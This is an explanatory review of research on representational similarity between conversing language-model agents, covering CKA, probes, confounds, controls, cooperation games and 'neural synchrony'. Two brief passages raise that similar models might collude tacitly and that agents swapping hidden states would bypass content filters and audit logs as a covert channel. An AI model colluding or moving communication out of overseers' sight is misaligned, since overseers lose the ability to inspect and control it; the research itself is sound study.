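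Mutual information between hidden states is hard to estimate. It is calculated from entropy, which depends on the probability of every combination of values, and no realistic number of conversations can cover the combinations of thousands of entries. Researchers must first compress the states or use approximations. Mutual information also doesn't show why two states are dependent. Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), who use it to look for groups among agents in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, warn that common inputs or shared prompts can produce it as well as direct influence.

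### Projection onto a probe direction

The measures so far use the whole hidden state, so they can't show what the agents have in common. A probe reads one property. The researcher trains a small classifier on labelled examples, which gives a direction w and a constant b, and then computes

score = w · h + b

for each agent at each turn. Two instances converge on the property if the gap between their scores shrinks. Different models need separate probes, whose scores don't share a scale.

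Because the output is a single number, researchers can track it with fewer conversations than CKA needs. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a direction that separates a model's usual assistant manner from other characters. In each subject area, Qwen 3 32B played the assistant in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns, with GPT-5 as the user. The team dropped any turn that fewer than ten conversations reached. Qwen stayed close to its assistant manner in conversations about coding and writing but drifted from it in conversations about therapy and philosophy. The measurement covers only Qwen, so it is evidence of drift but not of convergence with GPT-5.

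### The shared-input confound in numbers

A simplified calculation shows how far similarity can rise without either agent influencing the other. Suppose A and B are instances of one model with different 400-token system prompts and a shared transcript that grows from 0 to 2,000 tokens. Suppose also that a hidden state is the average of the contributions of all the tokens in the context. Each token in A's prompt contributes a vector p_A, each in B's prompt contributes p_B, and each in the transcript contributes s. These vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so the prompts and the transcript have nothing in common.

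After n tokens of transcript, A's state points in the direction 400p_A + ns and B's in the direction 400p_B + ns. The cosine between them is

cos = n² / (400² + n²)

| Shared transcript (tokens) | Share of each context in common | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.00 |
| 200 | 33% | 0.20 |
| 400 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 71% | 0.86 |
| 2,000 | 83% | 0.96 |

The similarity rises from 0 to 0.96, and the calculation does not depend on who wrote the transcript. Two agents that read the same 2,000 tokens of a novel would reach the same similarity.

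CKA has the same problem, and it is worse in studies where every conversation uses the same two system prompts, which is a common design. The prompts' contribution is then constant across conversations, so centring removes it and leaves only the shared transcript. In this simplified model, CKA is therefore 1 from the first exchange.

Real models can weight a short instruction heavily instead of averaging, so the rise could be smaller or absent. But the confound could produce an upward curve without any influence between the agents, so the curve alone isn't evidence that they influenced each other.

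### Controls

Several controls can each remove some of the alternative explanations.

| Control | What it removes | What can still affect the result |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-pair: two agents that did the same task in different conversations | Similarity due to the models, the task and the stage of the conversation | Real partners share a transcript and pseudo-pairs don't |
| Passive reader: an extra instance that reads the transcript without taking part | Similarity due to reading the same text | Differences between the reader's instructions and a participant's |
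| Time lag: A's state at one turn compared with B's at a later turn | Anything constant during the conversation, such as profiles and topic | Text that is new at each turn |
| Independent inputs: test material unrelated to the latest message | Similarity due to processing the same latest message | The earlier transcript, which is still in both contexts |
| Untrained network: the same architecture with random weights | Similarity due to the architecture or the measure | Everything the models learned in training |
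| No peer messages: the same number of turns, without text from a partner | Drift as the context grows | Any effect of the partner's text, including the effect of simply sharing it |

Pseudo-pairs need to be matched carefully with real pairs. Wang, Mishra and colleagues matched them on the shape and the stage of the game and, as far as possible, on the number of turns and whether the players succeeded. The agents' pseudo-pairs still had 14.7% fewer turns per round than real pairs, while the human ones had 15.0% more. A study of hidden states would need at least as close a match, because the length of the context affects the states.

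The passive reader is the most direct test of the shared-input confound, but it works differently for models than for people. A model's hidden states are identical when its context is identical, so a passive reader can differ from a participant only in the text it receives. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the reader receives the same background and history but no instructions to reply, so the comparison also tests the effect of those instructions. Another option is to give the reader a different buyer's profile and have it read the sale between Gwen and Oliver. If its states become as similar to Gwen's as Oliver's do, the shared transcript is enough to explain the similarity.

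Independent inputs let a researcher collect many measurements from a single conversation without disturbing it. After each turn, the researcher can copy both agents' contexts, add a test sentence to each copy, record the hidden states and delete the copies. Repeating this with 1,000 sentences gives 1,000 rows for CKA.

CKA can be higher for untrained networks than for trained ones. Cárdenas Piepereit compared the middle layers of two small models, Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5, and found a CKA of 0.013 to 0.015 for the trained models but 0.81 to 0.82 for versions with random weights. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes this to a few very large entries in the trained models' states, which dominate CKA. The comparison used at most a few dozen words, and having so few inputs may also have inflated CKA. Mutual nearest neighbours, a measure of how often two models agree on which inputs are closest to a given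 one, was higher for the trained models, as expected. It was 0.18 to 0.30 for them and 0.05 to 0.06 for the untrained ones.

Whatever the control, the relevant quantity is a difference between two changes:

excess convergence = (late − early similarity in real pairs) − (late − early similarity in control pairs)

### A human study as a model

A study of human conversation used a design close to the one needed for studying models. Poncelet-Romaneli, Glasman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning conceptual structure of referents through coordinated interaction*, asked whether talking about tangrams changes how people think of the shapes. Before the conversation, each participant alone rated the similarity of all 66 possible pairs of 12 tangrams. Partners then played 24 rounds of a game over an audio link, taking turns describing shapes so that the other could put them in the right order. Afterwards,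 they repeated the ratings alone.

The team used RSA to compare the ratings of real partners and of pseudo-pairs:

| | Before the dialogue | After the dialogue | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real pairs | 0.43 | 0.35 | −0.08 |
| Pseudo-pairs | 0.40 | 0.28 | −0.12 |

Real pairs and pseudo-pairs didn't differ significantly in similarity before the dialogue (p = 0.24), but did afterwards (p = 0.04). Real partners ended up more alike than strangers but less alike than when they began, so they didn't converge by the strict definition. Researchers would have concluded that conversation makes people think less alike if they hadn't used pseudo-pairs, and could have mistaken the final gap for growing similarity if they hadn't collected the first set of ratings.

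The excess convergence is small, at 0.04. The researchers tested the gaps before and after separately, but didn't report a test of whether the gap had grown. They describe the work as exploratory. The final sample was 14 pairs, although the paper gives the number as 17 in one analysis.

In a second task, participants heard a label and pressed a button to show whether it matched a picture. Across the tangrams, partners' reaction times correlated at 0.28, compared with 0.10 for pseudo-pairs. For everyday objects that the pairs had not discussed, which served as a control, the correlations were almost equal, at 0.25 and 0.26. This suggests that the effect was specific to what the partners had talked about. But each pair heard the tangram labels it had chosen, so partners heard the same words and members of pseudo-pairs generally did not. The team adjusted for properties of the labels, such as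 their length and similarity to one another, which reduces this confound but may not eliminate it.

The same group has begun to extend the work in *Dialog-driven conceptual alignment in autistic, non-autistic, and mixed adolescent dyads* (Bašnáková, Poncelet-Romaneli and colleagues, 2026), which reports preliminary results from 28 pairs of teenagers. The change in similarity from before the dialogue to after it was higher in real pairs than in pseudo-pairs (p = 0.013).

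### When a direction changes its meaning

A probe is reliable throughout a conversation only if the direction it uses means the same thing at the end as at the start. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that this meaning can change. They worked mainly with the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. They gave the model yes-or-no questions, each followed by a true or false answer, and trained a probe to distinguish true answers from false ones using the hidden state at the answer.

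In the first test, the user told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should answer every question with the opposite of the truth. After a few exchanges, the probe classified false answers as factual and true ones as non-factual. The probe might only have learned which answer the model was supposed to give, so the team trained a new one on examples with and without the opposite-day instruction.

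The new probe also failed in longer conversations, including one in which a model discussed its own consciousness and another in which it came to describe itself as a god. The probe still separated true from false answers to general science questions, but its scores flipped for questions about the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences). The researchers counted a denial as the factual answer to that question, which is open to dispute, but the scores also flipped in the conversation about divinity.

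Both conversations were existing scripts that the researchers replayed as though Gemma had written them. A live conversation about consciousness had a similar effect, but stories that were clearly fiction changed the scores much less. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model adapts its representations to the role it is playing rather than changing what it believes.

Another replayed dialogue was an argument in which two copies of a model took opposite sides on whether they were conscious. The scores swung back and forth as Gemma took each role. This is evidence against a simple version of the shared-input confound, because the scores can be opposite when the roles differ, even though both roles share the same growing transcript.

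A fixed probe can falsely show that agents have converged or falsely show that they haven't. Suppose a probe gives +2 to agent A, which favours a deal, and −2 to agent B, which opposes it, so the gap between their scores is 4. If the meaning of the probe's direction then reverses in B's context but not in A's, B scores +2 and the gap disappears, although the two still disagree. If it reverses in both contexts, each agent appears to have changed its mind.

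One safeguard is to test the probe at every turn on questions with known answers, including some about the topic of the conversation, because general questions would not have revealed the reversal. Another is to train a new probe for each turn. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) reports doing this for agreement between agents. The probe's direction shifted gradually, and each turn's direction was most similar to those of adjacent turns. But scores from separate probes aren't on the same scale, and late turns may have too few examples. For one model, Ministral, fewer than five examples of disagreement remained after the fourth turn, too few to train a probe.

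The evidence on reversals comes from a small number of conversations, most of them chosen to be dramatic. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and slight in the 4-billion one. Lampinen and colleagues also can't rule out that asking the test question changes the role the model is playing, which would affect any study that uses test inputs this way.

### Tracking similarity turn by turn

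No published study appears to have tracked the similarity of two conversing language models' hidden states turn by turn and compared it with pseudo-pairs or passive readers. Zhang and colleagues came closest. They recorded hidden states from both agents and used passive-reader and time-lag controls, but they pooled the turns into one synchrony score for each pair of models. Ko and Geiping followed their conversations by turn, as did Maiti and colleagues, but both groups used embeddings of the finished text.

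Older research has found strong internal convergence between artificial agents that learn to communicate. *How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018) studied pairs of networks that developed their own signals for identifying pictures. Over training, the two networks' representations of the pictures became almost perfectly aligned, though they didn't capture what kinds of objects the pictures showed. The networks' weights changed as they interacted, so the result doesn't show that two models with fixed weights would converge by talking. Researchers still compare agents that learn to communicate, using centered kernel alignment (CKA). *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts* (2026) reports testing the match between a sender and a receiver against 1,000 random shuffles.

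## Models compared before they talk: prior similarity and cooperation

Language models from different developers represent many inputs in similar ways before they exchange a message. This prior similarity could affect how agents behave towards each other, even if it never changes.

### The platonic representation hypothesis

In the best-known claim about prior similarity, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are becoming more alike in how they represent data, even when they process different kinds of data. As vision models and language models get larger, for example, they become more alike in which items they represent as close together and which as far apart. Huh and colleagues proposed that the networks are all approaching one statistical model of reality, which they named after Plato's idea of an ideal reality.

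This kind of convergence happens through training, between successive generations of models. The models never interact, so the hypothesis is about prior similarity, not what happens in a dialogue.

The main evidence comes from captioned images. Language models process the captions, vision models process the matching images, and researchers measure what share of each item's nearest neighbours the two models have in common. If four of the ten captions nearest to a given caption belong to the ten images nearest to its image, the overlap is 0.4. With 1,024 items, unrelated models would average about 0.01.

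Gröger and colleagues argued that part of the trend is an artefact, because larger models have wider hidden states and more layers, which both inflate CKA. From shuffled data they took the threshold that only 5% of chance scores exceed, and then rescaled the real score:

calibrated score = (observed − threshold) / (1 − threshold), or 0 if this is negative

With a threshold of 0.5, the correction reduces a raw score of 0.6 to 0.2. Across 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, it lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between nearest-neighbour overlap and capability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours but not on the overall arrangement, and called this the Aristotelian version of the hypothesis.

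Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can remove a real trend. Gröger and colleagues calibrated the best match among all pairs of layers, and the chance level of that maximum rises with the number of independent directions in the hidden states. In the first LLaMA family, calibration turned a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85, and Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from the features of single models. When they compared fixed layers, halfway through the models or at the end, the trend kept its sign. They regard convergence in the overall arrangement as an open question.

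Shi and colleagues also respond to Koepke and colleagues, who found that the overlap in neighbours falls sharply on larger sets of items. In a larger set, an item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it, so comparing the same number of neighbours is a finer test. In two of Shi and colleagues' tests, the overlap stayed nearly stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the set.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as "already overwhelming", though there is no consensus on what the representations converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations. For conversing agents, that philosophical question matters less than whether models that represent a text similarly also do similar things with it.

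### Similar encoding, different reasoning

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested this with language models alone. They gave 14 models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions, and recorded hidden states at the last token of each problem. They later added two models with about 70 billion parameters. They split each model's layers at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly.

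The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it, and 89 of the 91 pairs had a gap of more than 0.40. The models encoded the problems in similar ways and then diverged as they computed an answer.

Similar internal states did not go with similar answers either. CKA averaged 0.951 on problems where two models answered differently and 0.906 where they gave the same answer. CKA was also higher on problems that four or fewer of the 14 models solved (0.897) than on problems that ten or more solved (0.830). Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones.

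Each of these difficulty groups has only about 200 problems, few enough that CKA could be badly inflated. But the groups are almost the same size, so inflation alone probably doesn't explain the difference between them, and the overlap in nearest neighbours differed in the same direction. The finding also complicates studies of dialogue, because two agents' CKA could rise simply because they moved from an easy question to a hard one, even if neither influenced the other.

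Usama and Chang also trained a probe on one model's hidden states to predict whether that model would be right, and applied it to another model. The probe was correct 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions it used changed only 1.5% of the models' answers, or 5.5% in a version of the test with more problems. The models shared a little information about correctness but barely used it, at least in the linear form the probe could detect.

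Untrained copies of these models, with random weights, were more alike than the trained ones (a CKA of 0.864 against 0.612). Cárdenas Piepereit had also found untrained models more alike by CKA, but not by nearest neighbours. Usama and Chang found them more alike on both measures. They infer that much of the similarity between language models comes from their common architecture and that training makes the models less alike.

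### Eight games between 276 pairs of models

Neuroscientists have found that people whose brains respond similarly to videos are more likely to be friends. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026), Potter, Eisape and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in language models. They used 23 open-weight models from eight families, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model played with every other model and with a copy of itself, for a total of 253 mixed pairs and 23 identical ones.

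The researchers measured similarity separately from the games. They had each model process about 1,000 texts from Wikipedia and recorded every layer's hidden state at the last token. They computed CKA between every layer of one model and every layer of the other, then averaged the results. They repeated this with two sets of mathematics problems and a set of questions about misconceptions.

Even two copies of the same model score below 1 because the average includes mismatched layers. The highest score was 0.92, for Microsoft's Phi-4 with itself. The lowest was 0.106, for the 4-billion-parameter and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, which is odd because models from the same family usually scored higher than models from different families. The reason might be a few very large entries in the hidden states, which Cárdenas Piepereit blamed for distorting CKA in other models.

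Four of the games tested cooperation, which Potter and colleagues define broadly as aligning actions or expectations for mutual benefit:

- **Word guessing.** One model chooses a secret word beginning with a given letter and offers a one-word hint, from which the other has to guess the word. They play one round for each letter of the alphabet.
- **Public goods.** Each model starts with $100 and decides how much to put into a common pot. The pot grows by 30% and the models split it equally. After five rounds, each would have $371 if both always contributed everything, and $100 if neither contributed. But a model gets back only 65 cents of each dollar it contributes, so it would always earn more in a round by contributing nothing.
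- **Divide a dollar.** Each model demands a share of a dollar. Both receive what they asked for if the demands add up to a dollar or less, and otherwise neither gets anything.
- **Beauty contest.** Each model picks a number from 0 to 100 and scores more the closer it is to two-thirds of the average of both numbers.

The last three games have five rounds, and after each round the models see each other's choice and the reasoning behind it.

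To analyse the results, the team used a mixed-effects regression:

Y_ij = α + β × CKA_ij + u_i + v_j + ε_ij

Y_ij is the outcome when model i plays model j, and ε_ij is random error. The terms u_i and v_j stand for each model's own tendencies, such as being generous or good at word games. Without them, one strong player could make all its pairings look successful, because every model appears in many pairs. The coefficient β is the change in the outcome as CKA goes from 0 to 1.

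In word guessing, α is 8.19 and β is 7.23 when similarity is measured on the Wikipedia texts. The predicted number of correct guesses rises from 8.2 at a CKA of 0 to 15.4 at a CKA of 1, an increase of 88%. No pair was at either extreme, and between the least and most similar pairs in the study, the prediction rises from about 9 correct guesses out of 26 to about 15. In the public goods game, the prediction rises from about $154 to $197 between the least and most similar pairs.

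The increases per unit of CKA, in percent, were as follows for each set of texts:

| Game | Wikipedia | School mathematics | Competition mathematics | Misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word guessing | 88.2 | 58.0 | 63.3 | 59.4 |
| Public goods | 34.8 | 32.4 | 33.0 | 29.8 |
| Divide a dollar | 29.9 | 15.3 | 16.2 | 13.7 |
| Beauty contest | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 3.4 |

All of these effects are statistically significant. Potter and colleagues expected the beauty contest to show the weakest effect, because choosing zero is the only equilibrium and a model can work that out without information about its partner. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B chose zero every time.

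### Less novelty from similar pairs

The other four games were creative tasks: a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, a biography of an invented historical figure, a haiku about a whale and a walnut tree, and the best thing about a vacation. Each model first brainstormed alone, then received both sets of ideas and wrote its own final answer.

For each pair, the team generated ten answers and used another model to count how many were distinct. More similar pairs produced fewer distinct answers. The effect was strongest for the haiku, with 3.4 fewer distinct poems out of ten per unit of CKA. A separate model scored the quality of the answers, which showed no significant trend in any task.

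The evidence is weaker for the longer texts. After the team controlled for the gap between the two models' scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, similarity had no significant effect on the number of distinct stories (p = 0.66) or biographies (p = 0.22). Both effects came close to significance when the team repeated the experiment with less randomness in the models' outputs (p = 0.052 for each).

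A second measure gave more consistent results. The team estimated the mutual information between each joint answer and an answer the same model wrote from its own ideas alone. The estimate is how much better Llama-3.1-8B predicts the joint answer after processing the solo one. Pairs of more similar models had higher mutual information in all four tasks, which means the partner's ideas changed the result less.

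This may follow almost directly from how the task works. Similar models are likely to brainstorm similar ideas, so pooling those ideas adds little. In one example, Falcon3-3B and Phi-4-mini, which come from different developers, separately planned stories about a girl called Emily who has a dog called Max and finds an old map, so each had little to add to the other's plan.

The results suggest a trade-off in choosing models for a group of agents. Similar models coordinate better, but dissimilar ones produce more varied work without an obvious loss of quality. Potter and colleagues note that most such groups use copies of a single model, which would favor coordination over variety.

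### Other explanations for the cooperation

Similar models might simply make similar choices. To test this, Potter and colleagues added the gap between the two models' choices to the regression. In the public goods and divide-a-dollar games, similarity remained significant and the gap in choices was not. In the beauty contest, the gap was significant and similarity no longer was (p = 0.18). Controlling for the MMLU gap also left similarity just short of significance in that game (p = 0.064), but similarity stayed significant in the other three.

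Another analysis controlled for the two models' difference in size and for whether they were identical, belonged to the same family or used the same tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens). Similarity still significantly predicted cooperation and both measures of novelty, and it had the largest coefficient of the five variables in the combined analysis of the cooperation games.

That coefficient was 0.060, with outcomes measured in standard deviations and similarity running from 0 to 1. Taken literally, this means the most similar pairs would cooperate only 0.06 standard deviations more than the least similar ones. The repeat with less randomness gave 0.336 on what should be the same scale. With these factors held constant, the direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size.

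Potter and colleagues also calculated similarity separately for the early, middle and late thirds of the models' layers. In word guessing, the coefficients were 10.5, 4.5 and 3.5 respectively, and they fell in the same order in most of the other games. The number of distinct biographies was an exception, with the strongest effect in the late layers. Potter and colleagues suggest that cooperation depends on a shared basic understanding of words, which would fit Usama and Chang's finding that models are most alike before they start to settle on an answer.

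But the three groups of layers seem to predict the word-guessing outcome about equally well. Judging by the confidence intervals, all three coefficients are between 7.6 and 8 times their standard errors. The early-layer coefficient could be larger just because CKA varies less between pairs in those layers, which would make the slope steeper for the same difference in outcomes.

### Why this is not evidence of convergence

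Potter and colleagues measured similarity once, on texts unrelated to the games. Because the models' weights stayed fixed, a second measurement in fresh contexts after the games would have given the same scores. The study therefore did not measure whether the models' hidden states grew more alike during a game.

The word-guessing results also show that similarity can have an effect without convergence. Each round was independent, and one model gave the other only a single hint, so they had no history of interaction over which to converge. This game still had the largest effect.

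A simpler explanation is that similar models anticipate each other better. When GPT-OSS-20B played with a copy of itself, it chose "mystery" and gave the hint "puzzle", and the copy guessed correctly. When Falcon3-10B chose "moon" and gave the hint "night", GPT-OSS-20B guessed "midnight". The second pair had as much incentive to cooperate, but the two models associated the hint with different words.

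Potter and colleagues point out that giving a hint and interpreting one are different tasks, so a model may fail even when paired with a copy of itself. Shared associations would still help, though, and their control for similar choices doesn't rule this out. It covers only the three games with numerical choices, and the gap between two numbers is a poor measure of anticipation. Two models that each demand 75 cents of the dollar have a gap of zero, yet both get nothing. A better control would be to ask each model to predict its partner's choice before every round, then test whether similarity still matters among pairs that predict equally well.

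The public goods game is harder to explain this way, because a model that correctly predicts its partner will contribute can still profit by contributing nothing. Similar models might share a tendency to reciprocate, or be more easily swayed by each other's stated reasons. Comparing the first round with later ones would be informative, because neither model has seen anything from its partner before the first round, so an effect there would have to come from properties the models had before the game.

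The design is also correlational, because nobody experimentally varied how similar a pair was. Similar training data, for instance, could affect both a pair's CKA and how the models play. Potter and colleagues recognise this, and suggest using similarity as an indicator of such unmeasured factors. A causal test could train several versions of one model that are equally capable but differ in their similarity to a given partner.

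The finding still matters for groups of agents. If prior similarity alone helps models anticipate each other, it might also make tacit collusion easier, even if the models don't converge as they talk.

### Can one model use another's hidden states?

CKA can show that two models arrange inputs in similar ways, but not that one could use the other's hidden states. Cárdenas Piepereit tested this directly by transferring states between small models with different architectures. The first step was to train a projection network, a small neural network that translates a hidden state from the middle of one model into the format of another.

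On 20 new questions, the translated state was closest to the receiving model's own state for the same question 45% to 50% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. This was true for all three pairings of Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B, which all generate text from left to right. Translation from Qwen2 to FLAN-T5, which processes its input in both directions, did no better than chance.

The experiment then gave the receiving model only the placeholder "Answer:" and replaced its hidden state at the last token, halfway through the layers, with the translated state. The model generated 25 tokens. A trial counted as a success if the hidden state for this text was closer to the original question than to any of the other 19. In a control condition, the translated state came from the wrong question.

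| Transfer | Correct question injected | Wrong question injected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Phi-3 | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2 to Mistral | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3 to Mistral | 0.0% | 3.3% |

Only the transfer from Qwen2 to Phi-3 had a significant effect (p = 0.047 after correction for the three comparisons). This is weak evidence, because it rests on seven successes in 30 trials, with ten questions used three times each. Translation into Mistral had worked just as well by the earlier test but had no detectable effect on what Mistral wrote. A good match between two models' hidden states was therefore not enough to predict whether one model could use the other's.

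Even the successful transfers conveyed the topic of a question more than the question itself. A state from "What is the square of 9?" led Phi-3 to write about the area of a triangle, and one from a question about how many wheels a bicycle has led to text about how many legs animals have. Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that the transferred state had a causal effect, but that this doesn't show the models shared its meaning.

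The practical motive for such work is to let agents exchange hidden states instead of text, which could save time and tokens and avoid losing information in the conversion to text. Copies of one model could in principle do this without a projection network, because they already use the same format. But content filters and audit logs would miss these messages, since there would be no text to inspect. Cárdenas Piepereit's results fall far short of demonstrating a reliable covert channel. If agents did communicate this way, similarity between their hidden states would also be much harder to interpret, because one agent could have copied its state into the other.

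## Predicting one agent's internal state from its partner's

Two models' prior similarity doesn't change when they talk, so evidence of coupling has to come from the conversation itself. Zhang and colleagues recorded the hidden states of role-playing agents and found that one agent's state often predicted its partner's next state. They call this "neural synchrony" and describe it as the first evidence that conversing language models have an internal mechanism comparable to the synchrony between human brains.

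They reasoned that an engaged speaker thinks about the partner's emotions and intentions, and about where the conversation is heading. If language models do something similar, each agent's hidden states should contain information about the other's. But the states could also predict each other simply because each agent reads what the other writes.

### The role-play experiment

The SOTOPIA simulator supplied 90 scenarios, ranging from negotiations to everyday encounters. Each scenario comes with five pairs of characters from a pool of 40, which makes 450 combinations. A character has an age, an occupation, a personality, a set of values and a secret. Mia, for example, leads outdoor trips and avoids sleeping close to other people because she once had a panic attack in a cramped tent. In one scenario, two friends are choosing music to play at home, and one wants a favourite band's new album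 while the other wants peaceful classical music.

Six models played the characters: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and three versions of Mistral-7B. Each model played with every other model and with a copy of itself. This gave 21 pairs, with six within the Mistral family, six within the Llama family and nine mixed.

The team simulated the 450 combinations with three random seeds. Conversations lasted at most eight turns, and an agent could leave earlier if it considered its goal achieved. For every pair of models, the team used 6,500 examples from the hidden states recorded just before each reply, or about five per conversation.

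### Calculating the synchrony score

The score, SyncR², summarises how well linear maps predict one agent's hidden states from the other's. To calculate it for agents A and B, where A speaks first in each round, the team took these steps:

1. Match A's state at turn *t* with B's state at turn *t*. B computes its state after reading the message that A has just written.
2. Choose one layer of A and one layer of B, and use 80% of the examples to fit an affine map from A's states to B's. The fit penalises large weights, with λ = 0.1, a method called ridge regression.
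3. Calculate R² on the other 20%, which come from different conversations.
4. Repeat this for every combination of layers.
5. For each layer of A, keep only the R² of the layer of B that it predicts best. If even that is negative, count it as zero.
6. Average the results over A's layers.
7. Do the same in the other direction, using B's state at turn *t* to predict A's state at turn *t* + 1, and average the two directions.

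In symbols, with R²(i→j) for the map from A's layer i to B's layer j and L_A for the number of layers in A,

SyncR²(A→B) = (1 / L_A) × Σ_i max(0, max_j R²(i→j))

SyncR²(A, B) = ½ × [SyncR²(A→B) + SyncR²(B→A)]

Suppose each model has two layers. A's first layer predicts B's two layers with R² values of 0.5 and 0.3, and A's second layer predicts them with −0.4 and −0.1. The best values for A's two layers are 0.5 and −0.1. The negative value becomes zero, so the average is 0.25. If the score in the other direction is 0.35, SyncR² is 0.30.

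In the study, Llama-3-8B had a SyncR² of 0.75 with a copy of itself and 0.55 with Mistral-7B version 0.2. That Mistral model scored 0.46 with its own copy. The two Mistral copies, which had identical weights, were therefore less synchronised than Mistral and Llama, which came from different developers. This means that SyncR² doesn't simply measure how similar two models were before they conversed.

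The score from A to B can be high even if A's states predict little about most of B's layers, because all of A's layers could have their best match in the same layer of B. Choosing the best match on the test data also slightly inflates the score. Zhang and colleagues justify using the best match by analogy with brains, where synchrony links specific regions. When they averaged over more of the matches for each layer, the scores' correlation with social performance was still above 0.7.

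The team also checked the maps themselves on three pairs of models. The scores barely changed when no pair of characters appeared in both the fitting and the test data. A small neural network, which can capture curved relationships, did slightly better than the affine map for two of the model pairs and much worse for the third (0.59 instead of 0.75).

### Passive readers and later turns

The claim that SyncR² reflects interaction rests mainly on two control conditions. In the first, the team replaced A with a passive reader that had no instructions to reply, and tested how well the reader's states predicted B's. Average scores fell substantially in all the families. In the second, the team paired A's state with B's state one or more turns later, and the scores collapsed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that synchrony requires both engagement in the conversation and closeness in time.

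The lag result does rule out prediction based only on what stays constant in a conversation, such as the scenario and the characters' profiles. This matters because each scenario occurs with five pairs of characters, and a random split puts almost every scenario in both the fitting and the test data.

The size of the drop is harder to interpret, because the maps may be close to overfitting. Each fit uses about 5,200 examples, not many more than the 4,096 numbers in a hidden state of most of these models. For a map with no penalty and normally distributed data, the expected score on new conversations is roughly

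test R² ≈ 1 − (1 − R²) × n / (n − p)

where R² is what the best possible linear map would explain, n is the number of examples and p is the number of entries in the predicting state. With n = 5,200 and p = 4,096, the last factor is 4.7. If the best map explains 90% of the variation, the test score is about 0.53. If it explains 75%, the test score is about −0.18, which SyncR² counts as zero. A moderate fall in predictability would then look like a complete loss of synchrony.

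The real distortion is probably smaller, because the penalty limits the size of the weights and hidden states are highly redundant. In a pilot test, using more than 6,500 examples improved the scores little. But when the team kept negative scores instead of setting them to zero, some were below −30, so some of the maps failed badly on new conversations. A score near zero in a control condition therefore doesn't show that the two agents' states are unrelated.

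### Relationships between the characters

Pairs of characters in SOTOPIA can be strangers, people who know each other by name, acquaintances, friends or romantic partners. The scores tended to rise with closeness, which Zhang and colleagues compare with findings that couples' brains synchronize more strongly than strangers' brains do. They compared relationships only in scenarios about everyday life, because the bargaining scenarios always involve strangers.

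The relationship, though, is a description in the prompt that changes what the characters write, and romantic partners may have more predictable conversations than strangers. R² also depends on how much B's states vary within each category, since errors of the same size lower R² more when those states vary less. The score responds to the social setting, but this doesn't show that the models become attached to each other.

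### Synchrony and social performance

Pairs with higher synchrony also scored higher on the role-play. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b rated the conversations on seven dimensions, such as whether the agents achieved their goals, kept their secrets and behaved believably. Its ratings correlated only moderately with those of human judges, from 0.22 for following social rules to 0.60 for achieving goals.

The table gives the correlation between SyncR² and overall performance in each group of pairs. The last two columns give partial correlations, which remove what a third variable can explain. That variable is the models' score on a test of either instruction following or reasoning about long texts.

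| Pairs | Number of pairs | Correlation | Controlling for instruction following | Controlling for long-text reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 6 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Mixed | 9 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Llama | 6 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.99 |

The correlation stays positive after these controls, but there are too few pairs to support Zhang and colleagues' claim that it also stays significant. With six pairs and one control variable, a partial correlation must reach about 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The Mistral figure of 0.81 and the Llama figure of 0.27 both fall short. With nine pairs the threshold is about 0.71, so the figure for mixed pairs is borderline.

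If instruction following correlates equally with synchrony and with performance, each correlation must be about 0.99 to produce the fall from 0.99 to 0.27. The three measures would then be almost interchangeable among the Llama pairs, and the data couldn't show which of them matters.

Even these thresholds are too lenient, because they treat the pairs as independent. The six Llama pairs come from only three models. Suppose each model has a single level of general ability, and a pair's synchrony and performance both depend on the average ability of its two members. All six pairs would then fall on a line but provide little more information than three models. Zhang and colleagues added the controls because they noticed that newer models had both higher synchrony and better performance.

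More capable models could score higher for mundane reasons. If a weak model ignores its instructions or produces garbled text, its hidden state is a poor guide to what its partner will read. In a later experiment, the team left out four of the six models because they often produced broken output when asked to follow a format. A link with performance need not come from the dialogue either, since *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* found that similarity measured beforehand also tracks cooperation.

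### How messages alone could produce synchrony

A simpler explanation for the main result is that A's hidden state shapes A's message, which B then reads. Just before Gwen's model offers the television for $500, its hidden state already reflects that price. After Oliver's model reads the offer, its state reflects the same price. A map between the two states can therefore succeed without either model thinking about the other's mind.

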